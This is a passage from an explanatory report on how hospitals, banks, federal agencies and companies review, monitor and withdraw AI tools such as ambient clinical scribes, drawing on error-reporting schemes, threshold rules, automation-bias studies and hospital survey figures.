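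The Veterans Health Administration (VHA) authorised two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, for use with patients' health information. The department's inspector general (VA OIG) found limited coordination with VHA's patient safety programmes in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). VA OIG had warned in the review's preliminary findings that, without a process for handling AI risks, VHA had no feedback loop and no way to detect patterns. For example, ten clinicians in ten hospitals could each correct the same invented diagnosis and assume it was a single slip.

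The same problem exists between health systems. In August 2026 the US patient safety organisation ECRI opened its reporting network to AI errors, according to *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026). A small hospital that sees one odd note a month could learn through the network that other hospitals are seeing the same fault.

Canvas collected 107 comments from Hyperscribe's users over three months. In one, a clinician complained that the scribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own. Canvas rewrote the prompt and changed the speech recogniser, and comments about mixed-up speakers fell to two. This repair was also a version change, so a hospital that had tested the old recogniser would need to test again. Error reports fell from 79% of comments in September to 30% in December, while positive comments rose from 14% to 45%. But the share of error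 reports can fall simply because satisfied users have started writing in.

Counts of reports don't explain why an error happened. Surgeons hold morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review a death or complication to learn from it without assigning blame. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, propose similar meetings for AI errors and near misses. The clinician who notices the problem describes the case, what the AI produced, and what a safe output would have been. Investigators add the model version, the logs, and whether the hospital had approved that use. A group of clinicians, informatics staff and safety staff then classifies the event in four steps and assigns someone to fix the problem by a deadline.

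One constructed case concerns a woman with rheumatoid arthritis whose pill bottle lists a daily dose of methotrexate. Patients with this disease should take the drug weekly, and taking it daily can kill them. The AI recommends a refill at the daily dose.

- **Trigger:** incomplete records from another clinic and a wrong instruction on the bottle.
- **Mechanism:** the AI accepts the instruction and misses a well-known danger.
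- **Clinical pathway:** the patient could suffer severe poisoning if the doctor follows the recommendation.
- **Corrective action:** an automatic check on how often the patient takes methotrexate, and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills.

Little evidence supports the method so far. Two of the co-authors classified five constructed cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but this doesn't show that people outside the team would agree on messy real cases. Mui also co-wrote the Hyperscribe study. Still, the four steps would improve on a verdict of "human error" in the London case, because reviewers would also have to establish why the summary contained a false diagnosis and how it led to a screening invitation.

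Reviewers need the recording or the prompt, but the hospital may already have deleted it under privacy rules. The Amsterdam hospital OLVG keeps audio for a week, and University Hospital Bonn keeps chats for 30 days. A hospital could keep such limits but preserve the material as soon as someone files a report. Fear of lawsuits is another obstacle, but Mui and colleagues note that US law may protect the documents if the review takes place within a qualifying patient safety system.

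### Fixed thresholds or the committee's judgment

A committee that reviews results only at its meetings may act late, and its members may go easy on a tool they like. *AEGIS*, the threshold system from researchers in Stockholm, uses rules instead. It is meant for manufacturers that keep retraining their predictive models. At each update, it determines separately whether the new version can go live and whether the version already in use is still safe, so it can raise an alarm about the current version even when it approves the new one.

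In the sepsis test, the most important measure was sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases the model found. The rules ran in order:

1. Reject the new version if its sensitivity is below 0.65.
2. Send it to clinicians if its sensitivity is below 0.66, or more than 0.015 below the first version's 0.723.
3. Approve it with conditions if the incoming patient data have shifted moderately.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

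One version had a sensitivity of 0.702, which would have passed a minimum standard alone, but the system sent it to clinicians because of how it compared with the first version. The next version was slightly worse, at 0.697, yet the system approved it while raising an alarm about the version in use. A committee member would probably have asked why the worse version needed less review. A simpler set of the same rules would have sent this version to clinicians too.

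The researchers created several of the test situations themselves, including one with corrupted data, and call their thresholds illustrative. They also tried the system's check for shifts in patient data on real records from two hospitals. The check raised no false alarms. But at the threshold for a moderate shift, it missed every batch of 100 patients from the second hospital and caught all batches only when they contained 500 or more.

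A hospital that buys a scribe can use only part of this approach. It often can't hold back the vendor's update, so it can decide only whether to keep using the current version. The thresholds would also have to apply to errors that reviewers count by hand. *AEGIS* says that committee oversight, such as Duke's, complements its own rules.

It makes sense to suspend a scribe automatically when it crosses a threshold and let the committee decide whether to restart it. Suspending a sound scribe for a few days means doctors spend some evenings typing, but waiting a month for the next meeting could leave dozens of wrong notes in patients' charts. The restart needs judgment because members have to decide whether the vendor's explanation is believable and whether the error could happen again.

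### How well people check the drafts

Until a faulty scribe crosses the threshold for stopping its use, the main protection is the doctor who reads its drafts. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Omissions are harder to catch. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians with the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, and treats this as an optimistic upper bound. A doctor signing a scribe's note usually has only their memory of the visit, and may have seen several other patients since. If the invented hospital's scribe produced 200 seriously wrong drafts a month and doctors caught half, 100 would still reach the charts.

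Fluent drafts may also make readers less careful. NYU Langone Health tried AI-written summaries of hospital stays on 100 admissions. Residents, who are doctors in training, edited a smaller share of the AI's text than of physicians' summaries, but senior doctors found more errors in the AI drafts, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that shows how strong this effect can be. In it, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and the task was reading images,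 so these figures can't predict how often doctors miss errors in notes. But the experiment suggests that a scribe's good record could make its rare errors harder to catch.

Clinicians seem better at filtering out obvious faults than subtle ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared the AI-drafted patient replies that clinicians used with those they didn't. An automated checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per unused one. But a larger share of the errors in used drafts than in unused ones concerned clinical reasoning, such as failing to tell a patient when to seek urgent care.

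Vendors can supply editing statistics without anyone reading a note, but these statistics don't distinguish a note that needed no changes from one that nobody read. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes. Doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes completely unedited. They weren't necessarily careless, because the physicians judged 94.7% of the 356 notes they rated to be free of significant errors. However, a few of the rated notes contained errors that could have caused serious harm if the doctor had missed them.

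Fox and colleagues checked every note against its transcript and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of them. Some scribes wrote up a physical examination after a telephone call. The rate is much higher than in the pilot, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the pilot's physicians rated their own notes and counted only significant errors, while Fox and colleagues also counted smaller faults.

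*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases. For example, when someone mumbles a drug name, the scribe may guess wrong, and the doctor may not remember the name well enough to correct the draft.

A committee can measure how well this protection works by comparing the recording with both the draft and the signed note. Serious errors are too rare to produce a useful catch rate quickly, but smaller ones are common. If about a third of drafts contained some kind of error, a monthly sample of 100 would include around 30 drafts where the committee could check whether doctors corrected the errors before signing. If doctors corrected only ten of them, the committee would have good reason to keep its cap on volume.

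### Withdrawals and what prompted them

Hospitals have dropped AI tools for many reasons. Rush University Medical Center in Chicago tried an early ambient scribe in 2019 but couldn't show that it was worth its very high cost, and later moved to another product, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How Rush University Medical Center turned an AI setback into a success*. In Becker's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ’25*, a one-hospital system says it dropped isolated pilots that were unproven in clinical work or that Epic was likely to duplicate. UW Health retired its model for busy emergency days because staffing had changed, and CommonSpirit dropped a scribe vendor over patient data.

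*AI regrets?* in Becker's Hospital Review reports that other health systems bought whatever sounded promising and ended up with redundant or ineffective products. Reid Health in Indiana now defines the problem and the desired result before it looks at an AI product, and tracks that result after launch.

None of these accounts describes a hospital that switched off a language model because its errors exceeded a preset limit. The tools may have stayed within safe limits, or the hospitals may not have counted errors and so couldn't tell, or they may have preferred not to publish a failure. Setting a limit also doesn't guarantee that anyone will enforce it. A former Mayo Clinic leader alleges in a lawsuit that an AI tool with a 67% error rate went ahead despite its own safeguards, according to The Next Web's *Medical AI was meant to help*.

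It is also harder for a hospital to switch off a tool than for a person to stop using a personal chatbot, as the chief health digital officer of UC Health in Cincinnati points out in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems can’t easily ‘turn off’ gen AI after production*. If a clinic has added appointments because its AI scribe saves time, suspending the scribe means cancelling appointments or keeping doctors late. The committee could require a short practice run without the scribe before the clinic adds any appointments.

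A partial withdrawal is often enough. If the errors come from visits with an interpreter, the hospital can stop using the scribe for those visits and keep it for the rest. If a new ordering feature causes trouble, the technology owner can switch off just that feature, provided the vendor has made this possible.

Withdrawing a scribe doesn't correct notes that doctors have already signed. If a scribe limited to 2,000 notes a month has been leaving out allergies for two months, up to 4,000 charts may need checking. The hospital can find them quickly if each note includes the name and version of the scribe that drafted it. Staff can then compare the allergy lists with earlier records and contact the patients at greatest risk first.

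## How companies, banks and government agencies run the review

Many members of a hospital's committee work beside the doctors and nurses who will use the tools it approves. Large banks instead leave the review to specialists who neither build the model nor depend on it. US federal agencies follow a White House memo that puts senior officials in charge. Companies outside regulated industries can arrange the review largely as they like.

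| Institution | Who reviews | Power to stop a tool | Usual evidence | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Clinicians, IT, compliance, sometimes ethics | Advisory at some, binding at others | Vendor documents, pilots, chart review | Device regulators for some tools, and little for most scribes |
| Large bank | Validators who are independent of the model's builders | Set by the bank, but validators should have enough influence to get a model changed | Predictions compared with outcomes, and comparison with other models | Government bank examiners |
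| US federal agency | Senior officials and a chief AI officer | The agency must stop high-impact AI that breaks the rules, unless it has a waiver | Testing before use and a written impact assessment | Inspectors general, congressional auditors and a public inventory |
| Company | Usually managers from legal, privacy, research and product teams | Whatever the company grants | Whatever the reviewers ask for | Often none, or an audit that the company pays for |

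### Independent validation in banks

From 2011 to 2026, US banks checked their models under SR 11-7, guidance written by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Banks were supposed to use validators with no stake in whether a model passed and to review each model at least once a year. In April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve sent to supervisors in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

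The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the central idea of "effective challenge". This means critical analysis by experts who understand the model, are independent enough to stay objective, and have the standing to get it changed. Hospital committees that can only advise often lack that standing.

Banks usually divide the work into three lines of defence. The first is the department that uses the model, such as the lending department for a model that predicts defaults, and it is responsible for the risk. The second is the validators, who work in a separate risk department. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the validators' work is rigorous and whether staff follow the bank's policies. Under the new guidance, internal audit generally doesn't repeat the validation. A hospital could do something similar at low cost by having its internal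 auditors pick ten approved tools each year and check whether staff are following the committee's conditions.

Validation generally comes before a model's first use. If a business needs the model sooner, the guidance suggests telling users about its limitations and either restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This resembles a hospital's conditional approval.

In other respects the new guidance is less demanding than SR 11-7. It does not set an annual review, and it bases the quality of validation on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also states that ignoring the guidance will not in itself bring supervisory criticism, although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

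Some of this flexibility is sensible, because a small bank with four analysts can't staff a separate validation department. But under SR 11-7, validators could warn a lending manager that examiners would object to an unvalidated model, and that warning now carries less weight. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap a wider set of policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, citing growing AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

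### Where language models fit

The new bank guidance doesn't cover LLMs. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" but keeps older kinds of AI in scope. Under the same footnote, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover. Many uses of an LLM, such as writing a letter to a customer, would probably be excluded even without the footnote, because the guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates.

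A bank may therefore have more detailed federal advice about an old model that predicts defaults than about a chatbot that talks to its customers. Bankers have to sort out many AI concerns for themselves, according to the American Banker opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) finds both SR 11-7 and the guidance that replaced it limited, because the risks of generative AI and agents go beyond what banks have traditionally meant by model risk. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has called for an assessment of whether the existing guidance on AI is "fit for the future".

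The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order, but the term covers the same technology. OCC (2026) tells examiners to judge a use by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given the software, and how closely people oversee it. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Stanford's risk tiers for AI agents follow similar logic.

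The framework has sixteen components, according to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Several would be familiar to a hospital committee, including a written statement of what a tool is and isn't for, a complete inventory, and approval at set points in the tool's life. The framework also distinguishes a human in the loop from a "human on the loop", who watches the system and can step in but doesn't approve each output. Hospitals tend to describe a doctor who signs notes as in the loop, though a doctor who signs after a quick scan is closer to being on the loop.

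Morrison Foerster stresses that the framework creates no requirements for banks. Still, a bank would be unwise to ignore questions its examiner may ask. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, now have a similar aid. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. Regulators had already begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to Quartz (2026).

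The biggest difference from hospitals is that a bank has to assume someone with legal powers may ask for its file on a tool, even if that person now has less freedom to criticise the bank.

### Validating a model that nobody at the bank can inspect

Banks have bought models from vendors for decades, and vendors often keep the code, data or method to themselves. The guidance still calls for the bank's own staff or outsiders to validate these models. Validators learn what they can about how the vendor designed and tested the model, then monitor its output and compare it with real outcomes. When a model's theory is hard to examine, the guidance suggests that comparing the model with others may be more practical. This guidance doesn't formally apply to LLMs, but the OCC's framework says some of the principles may be instructive for them. Banks may adapt the testing for models that give varying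 answers or that vendors keep updating.

Suppose a bank wants an LLM to draft replies to customers' complaints. The validators can't predict what the model will write by inspecting its billions of parameters, so they test the finished product. They give it old complaints for which the bank already knows the right answer, and count the replies that promise a refund the bank doesn't owe or leave out how to appeal. They also compare its replies with those staff wrote to the same complaints.

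The model may answer the same complaint differently each time. If it makes a false promise in one of every 20 replies to a particular complaint, a single run has a 5% chance of revealing the problem, five runs have about a 23% chance, and 20 runs have only about a 64% chance. Repeated runs help find the complaints that produce unstable answers. To estimate the overall error rate, the validators would do better to spend the same reading time on new complaints.

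The scope of the approval is harder to set for an LLM than for a model that predicts defaults, which has one purpose. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026), a Risk.net feature, describes banks racing to understand "multi-purpose bots". If staff start using the complaints tool to decide who gets a refund, the validators' results do not cover that use. The guidance calls for further analysis and a review of the controls when a bank extends a model to a new purpose.

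Banks also have to consider their models together, since several may depend on the same data or assumptions. This is more pressing with LLMs because different tools can run on one developer's model. If the complaints tool, the fraud team's summaries and the staff search engine all do, a bad update could damage all three at once. A hospital committee that reviews its tools one at a time could easily miss this shared weakness, but would see it if the inventory recorded the model behind each product.

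### Boards and waivers in federal agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) in April 2025, sets the rules for the US government's own AI. Agencies had 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer, and the large departments and agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act also had 90 days to convene an AI governance board, according to Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy*. The Act covers 24 agencies, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. A deputy secretary or equivalent official chairs each board, and its members come from offices such as IT, cybersecurity, data and budget. These boards have more authority than most hospital committees but are further from the people who use the tools.

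The strictest rules apply only to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. For each such use, the agency must follow a set of minimum practices:

- test the tool before deployment, in conditions like those of its real use
- write an impact assessment, including a review by someone in the agency who didn't help develop the tool
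- monitor its performance and effects
- train the people who operate it and make sure they can intervene
- offer people a remedy or an appeal against decisions made with it
- seek feedback from users and the public

A federal agency must stop or pause a high-impact use that doesn't comply, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. Few hospital charters require this. Michigan Medicine's committee, for example, can withhold its endorsement, but no federal rule then requires the hospital to switch the tool off.

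The chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular use after determining in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. OMB kept this process from the previous administration's memo but now explicitly requires agencies to disclose waivers publicly, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. Agencies must also publish a justification, according to Hunton. Hospital executives can usually overrule a committee without disclosing it publicly.

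The chief AI officers who grant waivers also have a reason to grant them. A White House fact sheet describes these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", according to MeriTalk. An officer whose job is to spread AI through an agency may be slow to stop a popular tool, and the board above the officer has plenty of other business. A bank would try to have different people promote AI and grant waivers. The requirement for an independent reviewer helps, but that reviewer may be a much more junior colleague.

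The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors struggle to tell when in a purchase the risk assessment should happen. An agency that signs the contract before assessing the risks may discover that it has no right to the vendor's test results, which weakens its review.

### What inventories and auditors have found

Agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. For 2025, OMB judged it impracticable to list every use of commercial off-the-shelf software, so its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) let agencies certify such uses on a form instead. High-impact uses still needed individual entries. Each agency decides for itself whether a use is high-impact. If it decides that an off-the-shelf tool isn't, the tool is exempt from the minimum practices and may not get its own entry in the public inventory.

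In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI uses that support the evaluation of applicants probably aren't high-impact (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). This is defensible when a person reads every application and the software only checks for missing documents. But if a tool scores 400 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20, the software has in effect rejected the other 380, even though the manager formally decides whom to hire. An agency's board should examine case by case whether the software's output was a "principal basis" for such rejections.

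In September 2026, more than a year after the deadline for agencies to set up AI governance boards, the Small Business Administration's inspector general said that the agency still needed one, along with a strategy for generative AI and better classification of high-impact uses. Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, notes that Congress and its auditors had already criticised the agency over AI. The Department of Homeland Security publishes an AI inventory, but Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that the department and its immigration enforcement agency fall short of even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

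The public has these unflattering findings because outsiders could compare what agencies did with a written rule. The inspector general who found gaps in the Veterans Health Administration's handling of chat tools had similar powers. Most private hospitals have no equivalent, so the lack of similar reports about them does not show that their committees work better.

Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. If a board approved a tool on the assumption that a clerk would read every draft, losing the clerk changes the risk as much as a new model would. Agencies and hospitals therefore have a reason to reopen an approval when staffing changes.

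### Companies that review what they sell

IBM has one of the best-known company boards. Its chief privacy officer and its global leader for AI ethics have co-chaired it, and its members come from across the business. Each business unit has a "focal point", an employee trained in AI ethics who reviews proposed projects, handles the simpler ones and sends difficult ones to the board. A committee of senior executives sits above the board. Hospitals could copy the focal points, because a trained person in each department would hear about new tools sooner than a committee that meets once a month.

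Because IBM also sells AI, its reviewers can question the engineers who trained a model and ask for changes, which a hospital buying an AI scribe cannot do. But IBM may lose a customer when its reviewers refuse a project, while a hospital that refuses a scribe loses some convenience and saves the licence fee.

IBM's position on facial recognition shows how much depends on the wording of a commitment. In June 2020, its chief executive told Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition software. In 2023, journalists reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about £54.7 million with the British government for a biometrics platform that included face matching. IBM replied that the platform was not general-purpose and that the work was consistent with its commitment. IBM may well be right, but outsiders can't see how its reviewers reached that view because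 the company doesn't publish a record of the board's votes.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, took advice from a board of outside experts. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a limited police pilot of drones carrying Tasers. Within weeks, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing such drones to stop attacks in schools. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project.

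Axon's experts were independent and knowledgeable but could not stop a product, so they did not meet the banks' standard for effective challenge. They could still put pressure on the company by resigning, because their resignations made news and they lost little by leaving. Employees seldom have this leverage. An IBM manager, for example, would lose a salary by resigning over a rejected objection.

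Neither case involved an LLM, but both companies now sell LLM products. Axon's Draft One turns body-camera audio into a draft police report, much as a medical scribe turns a patient visit into a note. An invented sentence in that draft could harm a suspect, who isn't Axon's customer and has no say in choosing the product.

### Certificates and survey figures

A company that wants outsiders to trust its review can seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, published in December 2023. The company sets an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and considers how its systems could affect people. It then explains which of the standard's 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and suppliers, it applies and why it leaves any out. It must also audit itself and have senior managers review the results.

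An outside certifier first reads the documents and then checks whether staff follow them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter audit each year. IBM has obtained one for its Granite language models.

The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a company could run its processes properly and still sell a scribe that leaves out allergies. The certificate covers only the activities the company put forward, and the company pays the certifier. A hospital committee can treat the certificate as some evidence that a vendor keeps records and handles changes in an orderly way. It should still check whether the scope includes the product it wants to buy, and ask for test results separately.

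There are few good figures on how many firms have a committee that can stop a deployment, because surveys tend to cover policies or "oversight" instead. McKinsey asked a similar question in early 2024, and 18% of respondents said their organisation had a company-wide council or board with authority to make decisions about responsible AI. That authority might not include a veto, and the figure is now old.

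IBM's 2025 study of data breaches points to a similar level. Of the organisations studied, 63% had no AI governance policy or were still writing one, and fewer than half of those with a policy had an approval process for deployments, so under a fifth had both. All the organisations had suffered a breach, so they may be worse run than average, and IBM sells AI governance software. An organisation with an approval process may also never have refused a deployment.

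### When customers or employees bear the harm

Hospital committees mostly look for errors that could injure someone, whereas the guidance for banks describes model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". That definition suits a bank, which could fail if its models underestimated losses. But a customer who loses a home loan because of a faulty score may cost the bank very little, so a validator who looked only at the bank's losses could pass a model that treats some customers badly. Other laws protect those customers, including rules against discrimination and a duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit.

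Some of these harms are also hard to detect afterwards. A bank never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job. The banks' best method, comparing predictions with outcomes, therefore works only for people the model favoured. To learn about the others, reviewers can have people reassess a random sample of rejections without seeing the model's score, and compare the results between groups.

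Customers can switch banks, though not always easily, but employees have much less freedom to refuse a tool that ranks their performance or monitors their calls. They may also not want to complain to the manager who chose it. In Europe, the AI Act's requirement that employers tell workers about high-risk systems will give employees some protection. A company board without a staff representative is likely to hear about such tools mainly from the managers who want them.

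Lower stakes can justify a lighter review. If a bank's complaints tool promises the wrong refund, the bank can honour the promise and fix the prompt, so a short test followed by close monitoring may be enough. A tool that scores applicants needs more testing before launch, even though nobody will be physically hurt, because rejected applicants rarely find out that software scored them, so the company gets few complaints to learn from.

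## How many hospitals have a committee and how much they check

US hospitals answer a national survey about their technology every year, so their committees are easier to count than those of companies. The published counts cover predictive AI, and there is still no comparable national figure for committees that review language models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 had a specific committee or task force accountable for evaluating it.

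The American Hospital Association sends the survey to every hospital's chief executive, and the person who knows most about health IT, typically the chief information officer, fills it in. In 2024, 2,253 nonfederal acute care hospitals (51%) responded. About 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their record system, and 66% of those had a committee, which is slightly under half of all hospitals.

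Respondents could name several bodies as accountable, and 74% did. Hospitals named department heads (60%), the clinical decision support committee (56%), a senior executive (55%) and IT staff (41%). Chang and colleagues compare this to the three lines of defence in banks. The comparison is generous, because each line in a bank has its own job, and the survey doesn't show who does what in a hospital. If four bodies are accountable for a sepsis alert, each may assume that another has tested it.

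The 66% is also a share of hospitals, not committees, so if CommonSpirit's 150 hospitals all answered, its one committee could appear in the data 150 times. A committee accountable for evaluating a tool may have no power to refuse it.

### How much hospitals evaluate

The same survey covers three kinds of checks that hospitals did with their own data or their health system's. The table gives the share of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 that did each kind.

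| Check | Most or all models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Adding the first two columns gives higher figures, 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. A hospital with ten models would count towards the 74% even if it had checked only one of them for bias. The 57% matters more to a patient because it is closer to the chance that someone has checked the particular model used in their care.

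Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that checked most or all of their models for bias rose from 44% to 57%, and the share that did so for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%. The share that checked any models barely changed, so most of the increase seems to have come from hospitals that already checked some.

Very few hospitals said they checked none of their models. For accuracy, 82% had evaluated at least a few models and 15% didn't know, which leaves about 3% that had evaluated none. At a fifth of these hospitals, the person who was supposed to know most about health IT didn't know whether anyone had checked the models for bias. Another department may have checked at some of them, but if so, the results weren't reaching the head of IT.

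A hospital that answers "yes" may also have checked very little. Respondents reported what share of their models the hospital had evaluated, but not how many cases it reviewed or what happened when a model did badly, so a hospital that read 20 charts could give the same answer as one that read 3,000. Respondents could also count data from the wider health system, so a rural hospital could answer yes because the system's city hospital had run a test. Chief information officers may be partly responsible for the evaluations they report on, which gives them some reason to overstate them.

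The percentages also depend on which hospitals the analyst counts. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but a somewhat larger group of predictive AI users. It found that 65.6% checked most or all models for accuracy and 52.9% checked them for bias, four or five points lower than in the other analysis. Both analyses weight the answers by features such as size and ownership to make up for hospitals that didn't respond, but weighting can't correct for hospitals that didn't respond because they had little AI governance to report.

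### Language models spread before anyone counted the reviews

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals to the next survey, which ran from April to October 2025. It found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. Ambient scribes were the most common use, at 73% of hospitals. Hospitals also used generative AI for billing code suggestions (45%), messages to patients (42%), discharge summaries (34%) and chatbots that patients use directly (32%).

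The share of hospitals using language models built into the record system nearly doubled in a year, from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. In 2025, 68% of hospitals used generative AI outside the record system, and many used both kinds. The 77% covers both kinds, so the common comparison with the 31.5% overstates the growth.

Richwine and colleagues write that adoption "far exceeded" the previous year's projections, but that claim also depends on mixing the two definitions. In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals had a built-in tool and 24.7% planned to have one within a year, for an expected total of about 56%. In 2025, 61% had one, which is only slightly more. Hospitals mostly followed their plans, which gave any committees they had a year's notice.

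Comparisons between years also need care because the survey questions and the handling of "don't know" answers changed. Use of predictive AI built into the record system seems to fall from 71% in 2024 to 57% in 2025, but so many hospitals probably didn't switch their models off. The earlier question covered models "embedded in or launched by" the record system, whereas the later survey asked separately about tools inside and outside it. The 2024 analysis left out hospitals that answered "don't know", while the 2025 analysis counted them as non-users. Similar changes could have affected the figures for generative AI, although a narrower question would be more likely to understate growth than overstate it.

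A committee for predictive AI is a poor proxy for one that reviews language models. In 2025, 12% of all hospitals used generative AI but no predictive AI. A survey question put only to users of predictive AI would miss these hospitals, which make up about one in six of those using generative AI. Where a hospital does have a committee for predictive AI, the committee's methods may not work for generated text.

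Committees also have a lot to review. Hospitals with at least one AI use reported an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses on the survey's list, and one use can involve several products. Of the hospitals that used AI to draft patient messages, 77% got it only from the company that makes their record system, while 83% of those with patient chatbots got them only from other sources. A committee that relies on purchase requests would probably hear about the chatbot but could miss the message-drafting tool. Of the hospitals that used generative AI, 29% had tools they described as self-developed. Richwine and colleagues think these are mostly commercial models that the hospitals changed, for example by writing new prompts.

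The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) includes a question on how many of a hospital's generative AI tools come with information about their development and testing, and another on whether staff who use the tools can see that information. Richwine and colleagues report on adoption, uses and suppliers, but not on the answers to these two questions. For 2026, the American Hospital Association (2026) has added agents to the list of AI types and has separate questions on evaluating predictive and generative AI. The answers should show nationally, for the first time, how many hospitals test their language models locally.

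*The VIBE-HI framework*, a paper about software that health staff write with AI, cites a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders. Only 22% were confident that they could produce a complete record of their AI's activity within 30 days, and 29% had inventory policies that they enforced. The 22% figure measures confidence, so some of the other 78% might still be able to produce the record if an inspector asked.

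### Careful hospitals and early adopters

Everson and colleagues examined whether hospitals that checked their predictive AI thoroughly were quicker or slower to adopt generative AI. They counted how many of the three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring) each hospital did for most or all of its predictive models. They then compared this with its use of generative AI built into the record in 2024:

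| Checks done on most or all models | Share of predictive AI users | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year | Later, never or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 28.2% | 19.4% | 52.3% |
| One | 9.7% | 61.1% | 17.6% | 21.3% |
| Two | 11.0% | 55.0% | 21.1% | 23.8% |
| All three | 46.7% | 40.2% | 40.2% | 19.6% |

According to the paper's summary, hospitals with robust evaluation were more likely to be planning to use generative AI than already using it, but in the raw figures the shares planning to use it and already using it are equal. Comparing hospitals with each other gives a clearer result. Among hospitals that used generative AI or planned to within a year, those with all three checks were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those with one check, after adjustment for other characteristics. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5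 to 19.6 points, so the direction of the difference is fairly certain but its size is not.

Everson and colleagues suggest that the thorough hospitals had the skills to adopt generative AI but wanted better evidence that it worked. This fits the table, because thorough hospitals were hardly more likely than one-check hospitals to have put the decision off beyond a year. If they are right, hospitals that test their tools also wait for evidence before they buy, which would be good news for committees.

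A backlog would produce the same numbers as caution. If a committee takes nine months to review a scribe because its only data scientist is busy with sepsis alerts, the hospital will tick "planned within a year" even if nobody there has doubts about scribes. The survey doesn't cover what happened during the wait, such as whether the committee asked for tests, changed the terms or turned a product down, and researchers would need to know that to tell caution from delay.

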